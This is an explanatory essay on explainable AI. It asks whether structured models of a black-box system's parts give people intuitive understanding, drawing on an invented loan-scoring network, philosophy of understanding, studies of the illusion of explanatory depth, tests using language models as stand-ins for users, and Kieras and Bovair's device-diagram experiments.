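# Whether structured models of a system's inner workings give people an intuitive understanding of black-box systems

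## Black boxes and two ways of explaining them

A black-box system is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are black boxes, including ones that read medical scans, assess loan applications and answer questions in plain language. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why such systems produce their outputs. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make these systems understandable. One proposal is to use a structured internal model, which describes a system's inside as a small number of named parts with causal links between them. A person can step through the model to predict what the system will do. The usual alternative is an accuracy-focused explanation, which researchers design and judge by how closely it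 matches the system, regardless of what people can do with it.

### Readable and still opaque

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes an input layer, an output layer and one or more "hidden" layers between them. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function returns the sum if it is above zero and zero otherwise. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) compares such functions to a simple tax system in which nothing is due below a threshold.

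A network's weights are set by training rather than written by hand. Training usually starts from random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that developers choose the general architecture but not the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

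Anyone who has the file can read all of these numbers. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, asks why we call something a black box if we can inspect every detail of it.

A system can be a black box because its workings are secret or because they are too complex to follow, a distinction that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes from earlier work. A tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is a black box through secrecy, because its owner keeps the workings private, although its documentation suggests that they are not too complex to follow. Publishing those workings would make the tool understandable, but publishing the weights of a large network does not explain the network, because nothing indicates what each number means. Programmers give variables names such as "last_character_typed", whereas a network's parameters, as Gary Marcus's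 critique *Deep Learning* (2018) observes, are identified only by their location, such as a particular unit in a particular layer.

Size also makes networks hard to understand. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. To find the source of that opacity, Søgaard proposes adding one suspected property to a model that everyone finds transparent and checking whether it becomes opaque. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-else rules, can sort red cylinders and blue boxes from blue cylinders and red boxes. Its logic is nonlinear and anybody can follow it, so nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity. Neither does continuity alone, since some small statistical classifiers work with continuous quantities and are just as easy to follow. But if the decision tree has a million branches,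 nobody can say in general why it gives the outputs it does.

Søgaard argues that even a patient reader who goes through the branches one by one often can't pick out a short list of those that matter, because too many of them do. A judgement on a brief film review may depend on four positive words outweighing two negative ones, but as the review gets longer, the words that count soon outnumber what short-term memory can hold. Lipton (2016) had similarly argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a decision tree, though supposedly simple, can be less transparent than a compact neural network if it is deep enough.

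*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats opacity as a spectrum that varies with the observer's background knowledge and mental capacity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, however, that even designers with full access to the training process might not understand how a network learns.

### One loan, two explanations

Suppose a bank trains a very small network to score loan applications. This invented network takes four inputs: monthly income and monthly debt repayments (both in thousands), years in the current job, and missed payments on the applicant's record. It has two hidden units, and the bank approves any score of 1 or more. The whole network is:

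- unit A = max(0, income − repayments − 2)
- unit B = max(0, 2 × missed payments − years in job)
- score = unit A − unit B

An applicant earns 4, repays 1.5, has spent one year in the job and has missed one payment. Unit A comes to 0.5 and unit B to 1. The score is −0.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

The bank could explain the refusal with a feature attribution, a list of how much each input contributed to the output. A crude way to get one is to replace the applicant's values, one at a time, with those of a typical successful customer. This customer earns 4, repays 0.5, has three years in the job and has missed no payments. Swapping the repayments, the missed payment or the years in the job raises the score by 1, while swapping the income makes no difference. The applicant learns that debt, a missed payment and a short job history each lowered the score by one point. Anyone can check the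 list by rerunning the network, and it is exactly right for each single change. It has high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the system it explains.

The bank could instead give a structured internal model that describes the two units. Unit A measures the applicant's spare money after debts and a fixed allowance for living costs. Unit B measures doubt about the applicant's reliability. Missed payments raise this doubt and years in a job lower it, but it cannot fall below zero. The score rises with spare money and falls with doubt.

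The two explanations lead to different predictions when the applicant plans ahead. After two years, if the job history reaches three years and the missed payment drops off the record, adding up the attributions gives −0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5, an approval. The network gives 0.5, another refusal. Someone who understood the network's two parts would have predicted this refusal, because removing the missed payment already brings the doubt to zero. The extra years can't reduce it further, so only more spare money will help. A subtler attribution method might credit half of the shared point to each input, but it would then get each single change wrong while getting the joint change right.

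The example favors the structured model because its network, unlike real ones, has only two units, with round weights and an obvious name for each. The attribution didn't require looking inside the network. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, note that many after-the-fact explanations require only querying a system and observing its outputs. This is a large practical advantage when the system's inner workings are secret or enormous.

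Lipton similarly distinguishes methods that address how a model works from those that address what else people can learn from it. This distinction concerns what an explanation contains, not how to judge it. Researchers can check a structured model for fidelity, and they can test whether attributions help people predict. In the loan case, the attribution was faithful but still led to a wrong forecast, so fidelity and usefulness for prediction should be treated as separate standards.

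### Two things called accuracy

In this field, "accuracy" can describe either a model or an explanation of it, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates predictive accuracy, how well a model fits its data, from descriptive accuracy, how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Phillips and colleagues make much the same distinction between decision accuracy and explanation accuracy. Descriptive accuracy and explanation accuracy are both other terms for fidelity.

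A model's predictive accuracy can be completely unrelated to the fidelity of its explanations. A loan network might forecast defaults very well while the bank gives out explanations that have nothing to do with the network's calculations, or it might forecast badly and come with a perfect account of its errors. Lipton retells a medical case where this difference mattered. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This pattern was real in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The explanation "asthma lowers the risk score" would have had high fidelity, and doctors could have learned from it, but not from the model's good predictive score, that they shouldn't use the model to decide who needs urgent care.

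Some developers avoid black boxes by choosing a model simple enough to interpret. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has said that it builds its credit models with logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, partly because people can interpret the result. Murdoch and colleagues describe a common trade-off in which simple models are easy to describe faithfully but can predict less well on complex data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues summarise, disputes that this sacrifice is generally necessary and would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only when no interpretable model can match them. Where Rudin is right, an interpretable model can replace the black box, so there is no need for a structured model to explain it. Structured models matter for the systems that can't be replaced this way, and large language models are the clearest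 example.

### Where the demand came from

Early AI programs could be understood with little outside help. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used rules written by people and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. Héder recalls a related argument from the study of how people use computers. In a 1986 book, Winograd and Flores argued that a system should reflect the way its user mentally represents the task. Machine learning then replaced hand-written rules with models that no one had designed in detail. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks, and in the 2010s public concern over bias in criminal sentencing and credit decisions made the effort more political. There was also legal pressure to explain decisions. Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's data protection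 regulation, which both require some information about the reasoning behind a decision.

Researchers in the new field paid more attention to models than to the people who were supposed to understand them. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), Doran, Schulz and Besold counted words such as "explain" in the proceedings of several research conferences from 2007 to 2016. Cognitive scientists used them far more often than researchers in machine learning, vision or language processing did. They also tended to use them alongside words about participants and tasks, while the other researchers wrote about models, features and methods. Word counts are crude evidence, and cognitive scientists may use these words more because their field tries to explain minds. Still, a later survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), relays a call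 for researchers to study users' mental models, meaning how people picture a system, and not only to invent new explanation methods.

Those users want different things. An engineer debugging the loan network needs a long, technical account of its internal steps. A regulator needs to know whether the network meets the rules. The refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change. Doran and colleagues compare these differences to how a doctor explains a diagnosis, outlining the technical steps from the test results for a colleague and giving a patient a few high-level indicators. Héder divides the audiences more sharply, saying that the mathematical methods of explainable AI are for experts and that lay users can manage with something like "other users who listened to this also liked the following".

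That may be too little. From a line about other listeners, a customer can learn roughly why a song came up, but not what would happen if the customer's habits changed. Experts are sometimes in the same position as lay users. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) quotes Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, on the prospect of computer solutions that physicists cannot understand. Krenn finds this prospect unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand. A correct answer with a faithful printout of the calculation would not meet that goal.

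### The argument for structured models

The case for structured internal models rests on four premises.

1. The system has an inner organisation that a few parts can describe.
2. The description is true enough of the system.
3. A person can learn the description and step through it in the mind.
4. Doing so lets the person foresee and explain what the system will do in new cases, which is what understanding it means.

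All four hold for the loan network, because its inventor made them hold. For a real system each could fail separately.

Premise 1 has some support. According to Zednik, many deep networks learn high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and knowing those representations arguably does more to explain behaviour than knowing the weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) adds that a complex network can still learn simple representations, because training tends to steer it towards them. Neither point guarantees that there will be few parts. Søgaard's long film review counts against the premise, because when an output depends on thousands of small influences, a description in five parts will leave most of them out.

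Finding parts with persuasive names is poor evidence for premise 2. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and obtained apparent signs of social emotion using standard statistics. Feature attribution and several methods for studying a network's internal parts, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A structured model therefore has to pass a test of fidelity too. The phrase "true enough" deliberately leaves open how strict that test should be. The physics review holds that scientists can gain genuine understanding even from a "wrong" substitute model, provided they subject it to scientific inquiry.

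Premise 3 requires only that a person be able to work through the description. This is weaker than simulatability, Lipton's strictest standard of transparency, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation of the model in reasonable time. Leaving parts out of the description makes it easier to work through but less complete, which makes premise 2 harder to satisfy.

Premise 4 is a claim about psychology. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller et al., 2019), a review, says that a good mental model helps a user to interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and to know its limits. But people who study a diagram of a system may form a mental model quite different from what the diagram contains. The most striking recent case is encouraging but hard to interpret. Newsroom America reports that the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim had chess grandmasters solve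 board puzzles to learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the system's moves, though it is difficult to tell how complete that understanding was. They were also among the best players in the world, and they learned from examples, without a verbal explanation.

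## What it means to understand a system intuitively

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles got better at them, but whether they came to understand AlphaZero depends on what counts as understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt has a criterion that fits intuitive understanding, although it concerns scientific theories, not machines. As Lawler quotes it in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context, in at least one of its representations, if "they can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

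These consequences are the direction and rough shape of what happens, without the numbers. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving particles can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. Scientific communities differ in what makes a theory usable in this way. Some want to picture it, while others want causes or a principle that unifies many cases. Khalifa (2017), in a review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, reports de Regt's view that the scientists' own skills determine which of these qualities help.

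### From theories to machines

The criterion can be applied to a machine by replacing the theory with a model of the machine, and the scientists with the machine's users. For example, the invented loan network calculates its score by subtracting doubt about the applicant from the applicant's spare money. Someone who has learned those two parts can see that an applicant with no spare money won't be approved, however long their job history. Years in the job only reduce doubt, and even with no doubt the score would be zero.

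People can recognise a theory's consequences even when the theory is false. If the bank gave applicants a description of some other network, they could recognise all of its consequences and still be wrong about their loans. For someone to understand a phenomenon, De Regt also requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and contains no contradictions. Khalifa objects that a just-so story seems able to meet this standard too. This objection is weaker for machines, because people can usually test the story by running the machine on inputs that the story's inventor never saw.

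Lawler points out that de Regt's criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may be intelligible in some other way. An engineer who has to calculate every output of a network, for example, might still understand it. Lawler also thinks that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that someone finds it intelligible, not what makes it so. And the criterion commits de Regt to the view that citing a mere correlation can give understanding. An applicant who has noticed that the bank usually approves people from one suburb can roughly predict its decisions without knowing why it makes them.

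A definition that excludes this applicant must require knowing the reason for a machine's behavior as well as predicting it. Intuitive understanding of a machine is therefore the ability to tell, without exact calculation, roughly what it will do in new cases and why.

The audience also matters more when the system is a machine. De Regt's account draws its examples mostly from physics and concerns whole scientific communities, whose members have similar training. Loan applicants don't have a common background of this kind, so a model of the network may be intelligible to some of them and useless to others.

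### Understanding as ability

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define understanding by what a person can do with a system, partly because researchers can test abilities more easily than states of mind. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants. A hiring manager who can read its output knows that an applicant came tenth. A manager who understands a little more can notice when a rank is unreasonable. Harder abilities are predicting how the system will rank someone, intervening to change the result, explaining how the system works and, hardest of all, designing such a system. Training a neural network wouldn't count as designing one, because the developer doesn't specify how it works.

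People predict when they work out a system's output from its input, and intervene when they work out what would produce the output they want. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, but that intervening typically requires knowing which variables to change. A careers consultant with enough experience of the ranking system may be able to tell that April will do well. But if April wants to raise a low rank, she needs to know what affects it. So if knowing a system's parts is useful, the benefit should be clearest when people try to change an outcome.

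*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) makes a simpler distinction between comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how), each of which can be shallow or deep. Its example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" using a loop that repeats while a counter is above zero and lowers the counter by one each time. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song. With deep comprehension, they also see how the counter and the loop's condition affect each other, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the grammar takes deep enabledness.

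Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to depend heavily on each other, but an explanation can improve one without improving the other. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained explainers taught the board game Quarto! to 104 students without the game on the table. One group heard mainly about the game's structure (the pieces, board and rules), another heard mainly about strategy and what makes the game distinctive, and a third heard an explanation that connected the two. Students in the third group were better able to apply what they had learned, but their comprehension was no better.

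The effect was small, accounting for about 4.5% of the variation in scores, and a board game is very different from a neural network. Terfloth and colleagues had also expected the structural explanations to give better comprehension than the strategic ones, but they didn't. Still, the result is some reason to think people will find a model of a system's parts more usable if it includes what the parts are for.

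### Three hard cases

Suppose someone has a complete table of the loan network's outputs. With 100 possible values each for income and repayments, 40 for years in the job and ten for missed payments, the table has four million rows. They can look up the correct output for any applicant. They can even intervene, by searching for the nearest row that ends in an approval, but they may still have no idea what the bank cares about.

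If the bank changes the network by raising its allowance for living costs from 2 to 2.5, the table is out of date, but someone who knows the parts can see at once that applicants who only just qualified will now fail. Someone who has only the table has no intuitive understanding, because a complete table already lists every case and contains no reasons. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) makes a related distinction between functional understanding, which comes from treating a system as an instrument, and objectual understanding, which requires a grasp of its inner workings. Páez argues that functional understanding falls short of many of the goals of explainable AI.

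Suppose a student can recite the network's three formulas but can't say what will happen to an applicant who pays off a debt. This student doesn't meet de Regt's criterion. The student's understanding is harder to judge by a list of abilities, because Speith and colleagues count describing a system's components and their interactions as explaining, which they rank above predicting. They accept that people sometimes have a higher ability without the lower ones. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose work they cite, sets a stricter standard. On her account, people who understand why something happened can explain it in their own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. Because the student can recite the formulas but can't apply them to an applicant, the student has shallow comprehension and no enabledness.

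A broker who predicts well from a wrong rule is harder to judge. The network ignores job length for anyone with no missed payments, and none of the broker's clients has missed one. In their town, people who have been in a job longer also earn more, so the broker concludes that the bank rewards long service, and the forecasts are usually right. But a client who stays in a job for another year on the broker's advice gains nothing unless their pay rises. In an experiment on feed ranking, some participants also predicted well from wrong rules.

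The broker has learned how pay and job length are related in one town, but that isn't knowledge of the network. A person can have some false beliefs about a system and still understand it, though philosophers disagree about how much they can get wrong.

### How researchers test for it

In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how a given change to the input would affect the output, or identifies a change that would produce a different output. Speith and colleagues describe a study of decision trees that used both, asking participants to work out a tree's output and then find which values to change to get a different one. Researchers can also ask people to state the rule they think the system follows or to rate their own understanding.

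No single test detects all three of the hard cases. The table's owner passes both kinds of simulation but can't state a rule, while the student can state the rule but fails both simulations. The broker does well at forward simulation with familiar clients but makes mistakes when asked what a client should change. Another weakness of asking for the rule is that some people can operate a system well without being able to put what they know into words.

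People can also do well at forward simulation without knowing anything about the system. Anyone can guess that a program for judging reviews will call "I love the food at this place!" positive, because the sentence is positive. To find out whether people understand the program, researchers need to include plenty of cases that it gets wrong.

Self-report is the easiest method and often used with the least care. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) complain that researchers typically make up their own rating questions without checking what the answers measure. To replace these, they developed a scale of six statements, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", which people rate from 1 to 7. Even a well-made scale measures only how well people feel they can predict the system.

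### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overrate their understanding of how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Participants had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

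Several mistakes may contribute to the illusion. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Citing Rozenblit and Keil, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) add in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that people who can name a thing's main parts often assume they know how the whole works. This second mistake is more of a problem for structured internal models, because they supply the names of the parts. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to get, since people may believe they know whatever they can quickly look up.

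Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using feature attributions. Participants played lenders on a loan website, where a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with red or blue shading to mark how far each of the borrower's details had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP, a popular attribution method. Forty participants worked under supervision by video call and 107 worked alone online. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw their results. They rated their understanding after each stage.

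Among the online participants, the average rating rose from 4.33 out of 7 before any explanation to 4.75 after exploring the shaded table. They then answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group averaged 2.85. After the online participants saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, below the initial 4.33. Over the whole procedure, 72% of the online participants and 63% of the supervised group lowered their rating.

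Some of that fall is what happens when people learn they did badly on a test. The study also had no group that took the test without explanations, so it can't show whether the attributions helped. The earlier stages give better evidence for an illusion. The online participants' ratings barely moved while they wrote their accounts and answered the questions, so they hadn't noticed how little they could predict. The supervised participants spent over twice as long exploring the table, and their ratings fell significantly when they had to write down what they knew.

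Schuff and colleagues tested whether people who find a system predictable can actually predict it. They showed 200 people 20 short restaurant reviews, along with the verdicts of a simple program that adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The program was wrong about half of them, partly because it mishandles phrases like "wasn't good". Participants then predicted its verdicts on new sentences and filled in the six-item scale. How predictable they found the program had almost no correlation with how many verdicts they predicted correctly (r = 0.05).

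People's feeling that they could predict the program and their actual ability to predict it also responded to different things. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people predicted worse but felt just as able to predict. When the researchers showed the importance of each word as a heatmap instead of a bar chart, people felt more able to predict but did no better, although both formats carried the same information. With only 25 people in most groups, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and held trust and several other factors constant, people who felt more able to predict did moderately better, while people who trusted the program more did worse.

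Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews, which made the program seem familiar. In an earlier study with an invented program that classified shapes, where people had no such familiarity, their ratings did reflect how predictable the program was. If Schuff and colleagues are right, self-report will be least reliable for systems that do things people can do themselves, such as reading and writing. A separate controlled study varied how correct the explanations were, but neither Schuff's team nor Chromik's did.

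### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because testing people is slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model in place of the user. The model, which they call a simulator, receives examples of a classifier's outputs with explanations of them, then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. The researchers count the explanations as useful if they improve its predictions.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2025 study of this kind that Poché had led. They chose test texts so that the classifier labelled half of them correctly, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. Scoring that high requires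 matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which the simulators could presumably do because the same texts mislead both.

Explanations changed few of the simulator's predictions. In one task, the classifier sorted short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the dentist class with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators probably do most of the task themselves and make little use of the explanation, though they don't claim that simulators never use it. Explanations helped most when the texts were hard to classify, such as when the simulator had to tell anger from annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

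The 2025 study had tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator had to work out what each label meant. Poché and colleagues tested this fix with a deliberately worthless explanation that just names the predicted class, for example by putting the word "surgeon" next to the label "Class_0". This reveals what the label means but nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it outscored every other method of the same type.

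The simulators were small by current standards, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason step by step. Explanations slightly improved the performance of three of them, but not of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at the task without them. Poché and colleagues recommend testing several simulators on more of the classifier's errors, adding a giveaway explanation for comparison, and choosing tasks that the simulators can't already do. Even with those precautions, a language model can process thousands of words at once, so its success with an explanation wouldn't show that a person could hold the same explanation in mind.

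## What people gain from learning how a simple device works inside

Simple devices allow a cleaner test of structured models than AI systems do, because researchers know exactly what is inside them. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) starts from the common intuition that knowing how a machine works must help people use it. It contrasts this with another common intuition, that such knowledge hardly matters, since almost everybody can make a phone call but very few people know how the telephone system works.

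The two psychologists taught 40 people to operate a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Half the people learned by rote which controls to use, while the other half first learned what was supposed to be behind the panel.

### A phaser bank in five parts

The panel controlled the phaser bank, an energy weapon on the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. A block diagram showed power flowing from the ship's circuits to an energy booster, and from there to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The selector connected one accumulator or the other to the phaser bank, and each accumulator had its own firing button. Ship's power, the booster, the main accumulator and the phaser bank each had a light, which came on only if that part was both working and receiving energy. The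 secondary accumulator had no light. The diagram and its text explained how the parts were connected, but not how any of them worked.

Suppose an operator is told to fire from the main accumulator. The operator turns on the power, and the booster's light comes on but the main accumulator's doesn't. The booster must be working, so the fault is in the main accumulator. The secondary accumulator gets its energy from the same booster and may still work, so the operator should turn the selector to it and press its button. If the booster's light also stays off, neither accumulator can receive any energy, so the operator should report a fault and switch off without trying to fire.

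The rote learners memorised these responses as strings of steps. There were ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and everyone practised each one until they got it right three times in a row. Kieras and Bovair deliberately included unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. People had to carry out the firing steps even when the lights already showed that firing wouldn't work, so anyone who understood the lights could find a short-cut. Participants took one test straight after training, a second in which the researchers asked for short-cuts, and a third a week later.

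### Gains and costs

People who had studied the diagram took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote learners. They used a correct procedure in 80% of test trials, compared with 67%, and carried out the taught procedures about three seconds faster. The biggest difference was in short-cuts. A week after training, the diagram group took a short-cut 48% of the time when one was available, compared with 16% for the rote group.

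People who had learned how the device worked trained significantly faster on only three of the ten procedures: the first they learned and the two that introduced a failed accumulator. Rote learners took two to three times as long on those last two.

The diagram was little help with one of the faults. If the main accumulator's light is on and pressing its button does nothing, the phaser bank must be broken, so trying the secondary accumulator is pointless. About 80% of the diagram group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the malfunction procedures into a single habit of always trying the other accumulator before giving up. Most people can therefore miss an inference even when a diagram contains all the information they need to make it.

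Participants spent an average of 1,141 seconds studying the diagram and passing a quiz, but then saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so learning the diagram first was more than six minutes slower overall. At the same rate, people would have needed about 15 procedures to make up the time, although this ignores their better performance afterwards.

The diagram group was also more likely to decide, without pressing the firing button to check, that the device couldn't fire. This mistake made up 28% of the diagram group's errors and 5% of the rote group's, or roughly 49 cases against 15, even though the diagram group made far fewer errors in total. A rote learner presses the button because it is the next step, whereas someone reasoning from the lights can reach the wrong conclusion and stop too soon. Kieras and Bovair take the different pattern of errors as evidence that the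 *Star Trek* story hadn't simply made people try harder.

### Working out the procedures without instruction

If the diagram helps because people can reason from it, it should help a great deal when nobody teaches them the steps. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten students, five of whom had the diagram, to work out how to operate the device while thinking aloud.

Four of the five students without the diagram first got the device to work from the secondary accumulator, which takes at least five actions. They averaged 26 actions. The students with the diagram all started with the main accumulator, which takes at least seven actions, and averaged 7.4. Their average was above seven because one student tried to fire before turning on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, which was reasonable to check given the diagram.

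The researchers then introduced malfunctions. On the first run through them, students without the diagram averaged 23.1 actions per fault, compared with 9.2 for those with it. By their third run, the students without it averaged 8.2, about the same as the other group, so trial and error eventually produced equally good procedures, but the process was frustrating. In the first two runs, half of these students' button presses made no sense given how the device worked, compared with about one in ten for students with the diagram. For example, they pressed one accumulator's button while the selector was set to the other. One student without the diagram said, "It seems totally random", and three suspected the experimenters of playing tricks.

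### What a useful model has to contain

The diagram group's materials had combined several elements, including an entertaining story, reasons why the parts existed and a map of the controls. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these elements in an experiment with 30 more people. Ten studied much the same materials as before. Another ten studied the same diagram without the story, with neutral names such as "buffer" and "pulser" for the parts. Five read about the fictional physics of phasers, such as collapsing "energon rings", but learned nothing about the controls. The last five received no information about the inside of the device.

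Both groups that knew which control sat on which power path averaged 6.3 actions per situation. The physics group averaged 17.7 and the group with no information 24.3. The story made no statistically significant difference. The physics and no-information groups were so small that a modest benefit from the physics can't be ruled out, but it would be much smaller than the benefit from knowing the connections. Kieras also wrote a computer program that combined the diagram with general rules about how power flows. The program could infer the operating procedures, and it predicted how long people would pause between actions.

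Kieras and Bovair conclude that a model of a device helps only if it lets people infer what to do with the device. Such a model can be very superficial. The block diagram was far more useful than the phaser physics, which went deeper. By the same reasoning, people don't need a model when the device is very simple or they already know the procedure well, which is why telephone users manage without one. A model is more likely to help someone who is learning a new device, looking for a fault, pursuing an unusual goal or trying to recall a procedure after a long gap. A model can also be too complicated to be worth learning.

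This condition matters to the argument for structured internal models because a person may be able to step through a description of a system without reaching a useful conclusion. If the bank in the loan example told applicants that its network had two units and explained how units add and multiply, the description would be true and easy to follow. But applicants couldn't work out what to change without knowing which of their details went into which unit.

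Studies of medical diagnosis found a similar benefit for recall. Woods, Brooks and Norman (2005) taught two groups to diagnose diseases, one by explaining the mechanisms behind the symptoms and the other by giving the probability of each symptom. The groups did equally well at first, but a week later the mechanism group's accuracy was 0.52 and the probability group's was 0.43. In later experiments (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2007), people who knew the mechanisms also did better on cases described in unfamiliar terms. The researchers suggest that knowing a mechanism helps students reconstruct links between symptoms and diseases that they would otherwise forget. Kieras and Bovair propose much the same explanation for how people remember procedures.

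### Where the benefit is weak or missing

The results are less clear for more realistic systems. In *The user's mental model of an information retrieval system*, Borgman (1985) trained Stanford undergraduates to search a prototype online library catalogue by combining search terms with logical operators. One group learned through a comparison with a card catalogue, in which operators combined sets of cards into new sets. The other group read general background and a one-sentence definition of each operator. The system was harder than Borgman had expected. Students had 30 minutes to complete a preliminary test of 14 simple searches, and 11 of the 43 failed; the groups did not differ in this. Only 28 students provided usable results.

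The two groups did equally well on simple searches. The card-catalogue group did better on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Records of what the students typed show that the groups approached the complex searches differently, and Borgman considers the hypothesis supported. The support is weak, but the pattern fits Kieras and Bovair's condition, because students can do a simple search by copying an example but have to work something out for a complex one.

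When interviewed, only three of the 14 students who had learned the card-catalogue model used it to describe the system. Six of the 14 couldn't give any description based on a model, compared with two of the 14 in the other group. How well students described the system was unrelated to how well they used it. Borgman suspects that the interviews measured students' ability to put a model into words rather than whether they had one. But many students may never have absorbed the model they were taught, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

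In one study with the phaser panel, people did worse when they also saw the diagram. For doctoral research at Virginia Tech, *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, Staderman (2003) put the panel on a computer screen and gave each of 50 students one of five displays. Those who saw only the panel did best. They tried an average of 2.55 wrong procedures per trial and took 25.6 seconds, compared with 3.28 and 34.2 seconds for those who saw the panel with the block diagram below it. Staderman suspects that the combined display was cluttered. The panel and diagram had different layouts, and several participants said that they had paid the diagram little attention or hadn't related it to the panel.

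Participants also had little to infer, because each had a written list of seven procedures, one of which was sure to work. They could go down the list, and many did. Two of the procedures paired one accumulator with the other's firing button. On Kieras and Bovair's original device that combination does nothing, so anyone reasoning from the diagram would have rejected it. The statistics also overstate the certainty of the result, because they treat 1,250 trials by 50 people as independent. The study is poor evidence that diagrams do harm, but better evidence that people don't learn a model just by having it in front of them. Kieras and Bovair's participants had to pass a quiz on the diagram before they touched the controls, whereas Staderman's went straight from the instructions to the task.

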